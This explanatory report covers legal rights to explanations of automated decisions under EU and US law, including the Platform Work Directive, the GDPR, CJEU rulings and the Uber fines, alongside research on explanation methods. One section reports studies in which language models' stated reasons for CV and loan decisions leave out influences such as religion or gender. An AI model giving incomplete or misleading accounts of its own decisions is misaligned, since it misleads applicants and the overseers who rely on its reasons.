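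The courier would be better off with the rule itself, such as "We suspend couriers who cancel more than 10% of their jobs and have a rating below 4.6." Importance figures and counterfactuals are substitutes to use when nobody can state the rule in a sentence like this.

### Explanation methods that disagree

Shapley values are one of several ways to measure importance. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases close to the one in question. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in each input.

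Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four data sets. One data set covered 4,937 criminal defendants in the United States, with seven facts about each, such as age and number of earlier offences. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a widely used risk tool had labelled each defendant high-risk, then used each method to rank the seven facts by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of credit applications with twenty facts each.

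Of 25 data scientists the team interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. The methods measure slightly different things, so a conflict doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. But a courier who receives a ranking won't know what it measures, and the platform can choose the method whose ranking it likes best.

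Even with a single explanation method, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a decision. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a boosted tree model on simulated credit records. They used Shapley values to compare each declined applicant with people who had only just passed, then repeated the comparison using only the most similar people in that group. The leading reason changed for 32% of declined applicants.

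One of them had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the broad group, late payments explained more than her whole shortfall, and credit use slightly helped her. Everyone in the second group had late payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the main reason for her shortfall. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They also replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had written the simulation, and the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. In this experiment, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

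### Simple models and what they cost

A company can avoid most of these choices by using a model that people can read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a complex model after training only approximates what the model does, while a simple model's explanation is exact. This difference matters most when someone could lose a home or an income because of the decision.

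With the dispatch formula, for example, a courier can work out exactly how many points she loses, compared with another courier, because of a low rating. She still needs someone to compare herself with, but she can choose whom and redo the calculation as often as she likes.

Some models fall between a points table and hundreds of trees in complexity. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes points tables as the simplest members of a family called generalized additive models. More flexible members give each factor its own curve, so a rise in cancellations from 5% to 10% can matter more than a rise from 20% to 25%. The model then adds up the results. A platform could publish one small chart per factor, and a courier could read her result from each one.

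Researchers usually measure the loss of accuracy by AUC. In lending, this is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* takes as its baseline a 2015 credit-scoring benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, which covered 41 methods. In that benchmark, models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05).

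Later studies mostly find a smaller gap between complex and readable models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports 0.917 for a complex model and 0.900 for an additive one, so the complex model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found 0.94 against 0.91 in predicting hospital falls. Schwartz and colleagues found almost no loss on a set of consumer loans. They used Shapley values to pick the ten most useful inputs, 88.5% fewer than the full set, and trained readable models on those ten. These models performed comparably to a boosted tree model that used every input.

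The loss of accuracy therefore seems to range from almost zero to about five points. Even three points would matter to a large lender and to the creditworthy people whom a weaker model turns down. *Evaluating Explanation Methods* favours keeping the accurate model and adding explanations, since a predictor built from the explanations alone came close to the original. But that comparison tests explanations across many cases, while an applicant needs the right reason for her own refusal. The leading reason can depend on a comparison group she never sees.

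The performance gap between simple and complex models also varies from task to task, so a general rule against complex models would be hard to defend. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. A regulator could ask companies for those measurements. A company that gains only half a point from a complex model has little excuse for using one it can't explain.

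### What an employer could disclose about a language model

An employer that uses a language model to score CVs can publish the instructions it gives the model, including the criteria. It can also name the model and its version, describe the output, and state the score below which it rejects people. The instructions are the nearest thing to a written rule, but they only describe what the employer asked the model to do. Testing is needed to establish whether the model applies the criteria.

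Test results could therefore partly show how much each criterion counts, as weights do in a formula. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) add required skills to a CV or remove them, then check whether the model prefers the better-qualified version. An employer could run this test on its own criteria and publish how much each one changed the score.

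It should also test changes that ought to make no difference. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kinds of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Six small open models scored each CV separately against the job requirements. Chen and Xiao then took pairs of candidates, changed both CVs to the same new style, and checked whether the same person still scored higher.

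The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but its result still changed in 29.6% of comparisons. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design and a shift from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a full change. Larger commercial models may also change their results less often. For one model, Chen and Xiao broke the figure down by style and found that extraction errors changed the result most often, in 47% of comparisons. Applicants can do little about these errors, because they arise in the employer's software.

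### Stated reasons and actual influences

Language models can also give reasons for their scores, and an employer may be tempted to send those reasons straight to the applicant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that such reasons leave out. They had seven models assess CVs, loan applications and university applications, changed one feature at a time, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned that feature when the decision changed.

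Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when applicants belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses gave religion as a reason. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal and a tolerable one in the approval. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 3 to 5 points without citing gender. Some of the altered applications may have differed in other ways, and an unmentioned factor is not always improper. Even so, an applicant given this reasoning would not have a complete account of the decision.

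But there is also good evidence that a model's explanation of its answer in one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would quit. The observers were other language models. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger.

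The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can identify the main factors correctly and still omit an effect of three or four points from religion or gender. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%, or about one in 13, which would be a high rate for letters to rejected applicants.

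An employer could check a stated reason by supplying whatever the model claimed was missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models and quiz questions in which the "candidates" were films and people. In one set of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Three other models showed no reliable difference. In a pilot, about 32% of specific complaints were about a fact that was already in the profile. In hiring, this would be like telling an applicant that she lacks a forklift licence when her CV lists one.

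A model's decision can also depend on remarks in its reasoning that nobody would put in a notice. *Thought Branches* (2025) measured how single sentences in a model's reasoning about applicants for an IT job shifted its decision. A sentence remarking that the question was only whether to interview made a yes much more likely, while one noting that a candidate spoke English and Spanish made it less likely. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so an employer would need to repeat these tests rather than trust a single result.

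### Which legal wordings still work

The Directive's terms "main parameters" and "relative importance" suit points tables and additive models well. For boosted trees, a platform can average the size of each factor's Shapley value over many couriers and publish the ranking, as long as it also names the method and the comparison group, without which the ranking means little. Pedrazzi's *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management* (2025) cites "main parameters" as an example of vague wording that can limit transparency in practice. For a language model, the employer can list its criteria but has to test the model to find their importance. Article 9 makes no exception for models that are hard to summarise, so a platform that can't state the relative importance of its main parameters arguably can't use the system lawfully. This gives platforms a reason to choose simpler models.

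The GDPR's requirement to provide information about the "logic involved" is easier to satisfy, at least on a loose reading. A company can describe the inputs and outputs of any of these systems and how it uses the result. That description could include the whole rule if the system is a points table, but for a language model it would cover little more than the instructions and the procedure, and an applicant could not predict her score from it.

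American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and that the official guidance allows more than one method of choosing reasons. A lender with a boosted tree model can therefore comply, although two lenders with the same model could send the same person different lists of reasons. But the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A language model's own account of its decision isn't reliable enough for that unless the lender changes the facts it cites and checks that the score changes.

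An employer could satisfy all three wordings by using the language model only to extract facts from the CV, such as years of experience and licences, and scoring those facts with a published points table. The model would still make mistakes, but the applicant could see the extracted facts and correct them. The employer would lose the model's judgement of everything the table doesn't cover, and that judgement may be why it wanted a language model.

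## Giving reasons for a single decision

Article 11(1) of the Directive entitles a courier to an individual explanation, and for the most serious decisions the platform must give her written reasons even if she doesn't ask. The GDPR has provided a vaguer version of this right since 2018. Uber and Ola drivers relied on it in the Amsterdam courts, as did a phone customer in Vienna. They mostly won, though some were still waiting for an explanation long after the first judgment in their favour.

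### Two levels of explanation in Article 11

The lower level covers any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. The courier can ask why a delivery paid €4.10 when the same trip paid €5.20 the night before. The platform must answer in plain language and "without undue delay", though it may do so orally. It must also give her access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" with her. A call-centre agent who can only read out what the courier already sees on her screen would not meet that standard.

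The higher level covers decisions to restrict, suspend or close an account, refuse payment for work, change someone's contractual status, or affect the contract in some other essential way. The platform must send a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

Article 11(1) does not specify how detailed those reasons must be. The phrase "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" appears only in the next paragraph, which covers the platform's reply to a request for review. A platform could therefore try writing "suspected fraud" on the first day and naming the two orders with missing food only if the courier objects. She has a decent remedy, because she can call the contact person and ask for the facts.

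Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must still give the courier its reasons, because Article 11 also covers decisions that an automated system only supported.

Recital 49 of the preamble extends the explanation to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". If the courier waits three hours on a Friday evening without an offer, the platform might reply that it took no decision about her. Under the recital she could still ask why, and a useful answer would cover the whole evening, for example that another courier was closer to the restaurant for 27 of the 31 jobs nearby. Article 11 mentions only "any decision", and a recital cannot create a right that the articles omit, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. Each of the 31 offers to someone else was also arguably a decision about her, which Article 11 would cover.

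The one large exclusion from Article 11 covers people who are also "business users" under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, roughly meaning traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. Article 11(5) excludes them from the whole article, including explanations, although the preamble suggests the exclusion is limited to human review. A self-employed plumber who finds customers through an app might be a business user. Uber drivers probably aren't, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and is more than an intermediary.

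The 2019 regulation would still entitle the plumber to a statement of reasons if the platform restricted, suspended or closed his account. The statement must refer to the specific facts that led to the decision, which is a more exact requirement than the one in Article 11(1). But he would have no equivalent right to ask about smaller decisions, such as the price of one job.

### What Uber and Ola drivers asked for and received

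For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the "meaningful information" required by Article 15 of the GDPR meant a general account of how a system works or the reasons for a particular decision. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

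The drivers appealed for more information, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases on 4 April 2023. They wanted to know how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. They wanted Ola to disclose the "fraud probability score" and the "earning profile" and to explain how it allocated rides, according to a second WageIndicator summary. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know what they had supposedly done.

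The court granted most of these requests but rejected one driver's. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the court required a company to disclose the factors it took into account and their respective weights "at an aggregate level". The information must also be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court ruled that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could disclose only part of the information.

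Metikoš considers it a weakness that the court limited the right to solely automated decisions. He argues that the wording also allows a broader reading, and points out that the Austrian data-protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The Uber drivers met the court's condition only because it regarded the human review of their deactivations as symbolic. If Uber's staff had reviewed the deactivations properly, the drivers might have had no right to an explanation of the program that flagged them.

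The drivers' win left open how much Uber would tell them. In October 2023 the district court examined what Uber had sent to three of the deactivated drivers. Two of them, from the UK and Portugal, had received more detail about the human review but nothing about the automated flags that triggered it, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' own union, ADCU. The €584,000 penalty had built up at €4,000 a day, and the judge refused to cap it. She also remarked that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

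The judge accepted the explanation that the third driver had received, which *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes in detail. An automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a cancellation fee, the number of rides he had completed, and the ratio between the two in a given period. The rule flagged possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees within a short time.

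The driver objected that he still didn't know what limit Uber had set for the ratio. The judge sided with Uber, which argued that publishing the limit would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below it. This seems a reasonable compromise in fraud cases. The driver could still argue that his passengers really had failed to turn up, but he couldn't check whether his ratio was above the limit or whether Uber had applied the same limit to everyone else.

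Regulators also enforced Uber's obligations to the wider group of drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the original complaint. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and one of the two findings was that Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority's published summary does not divide the fine between the two findings, so it does not show how much was for failing to inform drivers. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (Toby Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

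### The credit score behind a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of the dispute about "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as not creditworthy.

When CK asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her even indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the Viennese court needed to know exactly what to make the agency hand over.

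The court asked an expert, who said CK should get the data used for each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

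The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their own case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the system is complicated. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

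The court reasoned that an explanation should help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give their point of view and contest an automated decision. CK couldn't contest a calculation she couldn't follow. The ruling leaves room for publishing simple rules. A sum of three weighted factors, like the courier's dispatch score, is hardly a "complex mathematical formula", and a points table might be the clearest explanation.

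For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how much a change in the data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the same strengths and gaps as for any learned model. If the court found that the score the agency showed CK differed from the one that had led to her refusal, the agency also had to explain why. Without that requirement, it could have described a procedure that had nothing to do with her refusal.

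The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see.

This affects the Amsterdam compromise over fraud. A full counterfactual for the third driver ("with four fewer paid cancellations, we would not have flagged you") would reveal the limit, or something close to it. Uber could probably still keep the ratio from him, but if it called the ratio a trade secret, it would have to show the ratio to a judge or the regulator, who could at least check whether his figures were above it.

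More case law and guidance will follow. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, and in April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on draft guidance that covers the boundary between general and specific explanations, PPC Land reports.

### Explanation rights for AI, credit and hiring

In 2023, Metikoš complained that the Commission's draft of the AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version gives anyone affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it should matter more to job applicants than to couriers or borrowers.

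It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers a different chapter of the Act, which suggests that the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed chapter includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an employer could argue that it does not yet use a high-risk system.

Borrowers have a newer right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is only part of the decision, as under the Platform Work Directive. A refused borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

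Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give an adverse action notice with specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, also from the 1970s, adds duties when the lender relied on a credit report. Neither law mentions AI.

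The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied the first of these laws to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. Under these, a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision, or tick the nearest reason on the sample form if the true reason was something else. Such circulars do not bind lenders, and the Bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025. A borrower would be unwise to base a claim on the circulars, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and from Regulation B, which implements it.

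Colorado tried to apply a similar requirement to AI decisions in general. Its 2024 law would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision in hiring, lending, housing and other fields, and how far the AI system had contributed to it. The state postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it, which is closer to Article 86 than to an adverse action notice.

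| Law | Trigger | What the person gets | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11(1) | Any decision that a system takes or supports | An explanation and a contact person; written reasons for suspension, refused pay and similar decisions | Without undue delay; written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Business users under the 2019 regulation |
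| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | One month, with a possible extension of two | Rights of others, including trade secrets, as weighed by an authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a decision based on a high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects, that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Another EU law gives the right, or EU or national law restricts it |
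| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment involving automated processing of personal data | Notice of the processing with any refusal; an explanation on request | Refusal notice without delay; none stated for the explanation | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit or worse terms | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | Usually 30 days after a complete application | Lighter rules for some business credit |
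| Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse decision based even partly on a credit or background report | The reporting agency's name and the right to see and dispute the report; for credit, also the score and its key factors | No fixed period; employers must send the report before they act | Decisions that use no such report |
| Colorado's 2026 law | An adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | A description of the decision and of the technology's role | 30 days | Technology without material influence |

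The Directive is the only EU law in the table that sets a deadline for written reasons and requires the platform to send them without being asked. In this respect it resembles American credit law more than the GDPR. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved or that she has a right to an explanation, so she may not know to ask for one.

### Three letters

The differences are easier to see in what a person would actually read. Our courier would receive something like this on the morning of her suspension:

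> We have suspended your account from today because customers reported missing food from two of your deliveries on Tuesday: order 4471 at 19:40 and order 4502 at 20:25. Our fraud-detection program flagged the reports, and a member of staff decided to suspend you. You can call Marta Ruiz on the number below to discuss the facts and our reasons.

The letter is useful to the rider mainly because it gives the order numbers. If the platform has attached complaints about another rider to her account, she can see at once that she never carried those orders. Article 11(1) does not expressly require order numbers, so national law or the courts will have to establish that "reasons" include the underlying facts.

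A woman in Austria who applies for a loan of €8,000 to buy a car would read less at first. The refusal itself would tell her that the lender had used automated processing and how to contest the result. If she then asked for an explanation, the lender could write:

> Our software assessed your income, your repayments on other loans and your credit-bureau score. Your repayments of €520 a month counted most against you. If they had been below €400 and everything else had stayed the same, the software would have rated you as creditworthy.

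The last sentence is the kind of counterfactual that the CJEU suggested, though the lender could choose another way to explain the result. An American lender would send a shorter text without waiting for a request:

> Principal reasons for our decision: excessive obligations in relation to income; number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report. Your credit score was 652, on a scale from 300 to 850.

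This borrower gets two reasons and a number within a month. She doesn't learn how much debt would have been acceptable, because a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. The Austrian borrower could learn that if she knows to ask.

The third person applied for a job in a warehouse. Under Article 86, once it has effect, she could ask the employer for an explanation and read:

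> Software ranked the 140 applications for this job by comparing each CV with our criteria. A recruiter read the 20 highest-ranked CVs, and yours was not among them. It ranked low mainly because the software found no forklift licence in it.

She may already have a right to much of this. Nobody read her CV, so the rejection looks solely automated and the GDPR should apply. If the recruiter had glanced at all 140 CVs, she would have to argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that he drew strongly on the ranking. If she had applied to a courier platform instead, she would have received the general rule before the selection started, but no explanation under Article 11. In most American states she would receive no reasons, though an employer that used a background report would have to send her a copy before rejecting her, and she could dispute errors in it.

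### Who can act on a reason

Lawmakers might object that reasons are useful only to people who can act on them, and that most applicants and many borrowers can't. The three letters partly support this. The courier can point out the mistaken orders the same day and try to recover the account. The borrower can pay off some debt and apply again, but that may take a year. The applicant won't get the job whatever she learns, although she could move her forklift licence to the top of her CV before applying elsewhere.

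The objection is too narrow if "act" means changing one's own behaviour. CK could not change her date of birth or her sex, but if either had lowered her score, she would have wanted to know, because she could then have complained of discrimination. A reason that offers no way to improve can be the strongest ground for contesting a decision. In such cases, a counterfactual is a poor explanation on its own, because a company that picks changes a person could realistically make will leave out her age and sex.

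Someone else may also be able to act for her. WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, has brought a collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands over automated pay and ride allocation. It obtained ride records through access requests and had the consultancy Oxera analyse them. According to *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from WIE International's summons, Oxera provisionally estimates that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337.

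These figures come from a claimant, and drivers who send access requests may differ from those who don't. The figures are also based on raw ride data rather than on reasons given for decisions. Still, no single driver could have produced them from his own data. Suspension letters could serve the same purpose if they gave the facts. A union with 300 letters could check how often the program flags couriers after two complaints, even if most of those couriers had stopped working for the platform. Rejected applicants rarely know one another, so their letters would usually stay separate unless a regulator collected them.

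A duty to give written reasons could also help people who never read them. If the platform must send its reasons by the day of the suspension, someone has to write them while the decision is fresh, and may notice that the evidence is weak. This benefit depends on the reasons being specific to the case, because otherwise a program could insert "suspected fraud" into a template without anyone looking at the evidence.

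A prompt explanation matters more to a suspended courier than to the applicant, who could use hers just as well a month later. The courier loses income every day, so the Directive's same-day deadline may help her more than any improvement in what the explanation says. The Amsterdam driver whose explanation satisfied the court received it at least two years after Uber had closed his account.

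## Human decisions and human review

A suspended courier who wants her account back needs someone with the authority to reopen it. Article 10(5) of the Directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend her, and Article 11 lets her ask the platform to review it. Both rules rely on people noticing when software is wrong. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss its errors unless they have information the software lacks.

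### A human decision before a suspension

Article 10(5) requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's contract or account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment", be "taken by a human being". There are no exceptions, even for a block that lasts an hour. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver seems drunk, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend him.

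Platforms and couriers will probably argue about what counts as "equivalent detriment". A dispatch program could leave a courier's account open but rank her so low that she gets no offers all week. She would lose as much income as if the platform had suspended her, although no single decision caused the loss. Article 10(5) also omits refusal of payment, which Article 11 mentions, so a platform might let software withhold the fee for one delivery as long as it sends written reasons.

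The rule that a human must make the decision doesn't specify how much thought he must give it. An employee who confirms 200 flags an hour has hardly decided anything, but the platform will say that he has. Article 10(2) goes further by requiring the platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". The platform must not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. Without this protection, an employee's safest course is to agree with the fraud program. If he often overrules it, he will sometimes reopen a thief's account, and his manager will hear about that more often than about the honest couriers he reinstated.

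The protection covers people responsible for "oversight and evaluation", but Articles 10(5) and 11 do not repeat it. The employee who decides on suspensions and the contact person who discusses them with couriers may therefore lack it. National laws could explicitly protect both.

### Review on request

Under Article 11(2), the courier or her representative can ask the platform to review any decision that an automated system took or supported. She can therefore contest the price of one delivery as well as a suspension. The platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply, and a suspended account can stay closed while she waits. Although the article's heading is "Human review", Article 11(2) doesn't specify who must carry out the review, so the employee who suspended her could apparently check his own decision.

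If the decision infringed her rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it, or to compensate her where correction is impossible. The platform must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or withdrawing the system. One courier's complaint about another rider's missing food could therefore lead to a fix for everyone whose records the platform has mixed up.

The deadline for correcting a decision can fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. The reply is due within two weeks of the request, but the correction is due within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If a platform suspends a worker on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but on a literal reading it should have corrected the mistake by 15 March. The platform could argue that the correction period starts with its decision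 on the review. National legislators could settle this by stating which decision counts.

A courier who earns €80 a day, five days a week, loses €800 if her account is closed for two weeks. The platform may reopen it and say that it has corrected the decision and owes her nothing more. Article 18 gives her a better basis for claiming the lost earnings because it provides a general right to compensation for breaches of the Directive.

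### Business users

Article 11(5) excludes business users from Article 11, so the self-employed plumber can't demand a review within two weeks. Article 10 has no such exception, so a human must still make any decision to close his account. For complaints, he has to rely on the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which requires online intermediaries, except small ones, to run a free internal complaints system and deal with complaints within a reasonable time. This procedure is weaker than the one in Article 11, but the EU may have wanted to spare platforms from running both for the same person.

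If the EU repealed that regulation entirely, Article 11(5) would refer to a definition of "business user" that no longer existed. Partly for this reason, the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft would keep selected definitions and the complaints system.

### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR's Article 22 covers employers and lenders as well as platforms, but only if a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. Even then, its exceptions for contracts and consent often allow a company to let software decide first and involve a person only if someone complains, which the Directive's Article 10(5) forbids. The company normally has a month to respond.

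A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, if the involvement is real. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data-protection authority argued in draft guidance of March 2025 that assessors must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must do so when warranted.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of this problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which it decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. If that was right, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA did not have to give one and the bank did not know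 how the score had been produced.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Having a bank employee involved therefore did not take the score outside Article 22. The court also confirmed that the article is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

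The court did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score is probably covered, while one that treats the score as one factor among five may not be. A refused borrower can't tell which kind of lender she dealt with. A courier can get reasons and a review without knowing how heavily the platform relied on its system, because the Directive also covers systems that only support a decision. Article 10(5) requires a human to take the decision, and she could still use the court's reasoning to argue that an employee who almost always follows the fraud program has not done so.

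### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The second change matters more in practice, because a bank with loan officers currently has trouble claiming that it needs fully automated decisions.

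EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The member states have been more cautious than the Commission. Their first draft appeared to keep the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's May draft also keeps Article 22 worded as a right, but its preamble still seems to allow a company to automate a decision that a human could take. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

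Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the negotiating position that the governments agreed in October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and that negotiations can begin only then. EU leaders had wanted an agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026). For now, the version of Article 22 that Uber violated remains in force.

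### The fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers that eventually numbered 171. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL, the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

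The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, imposed the fine of €824,990,000 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to take detours to inflate fares or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. It had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which breached Article 22. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little under Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when they collect their data.

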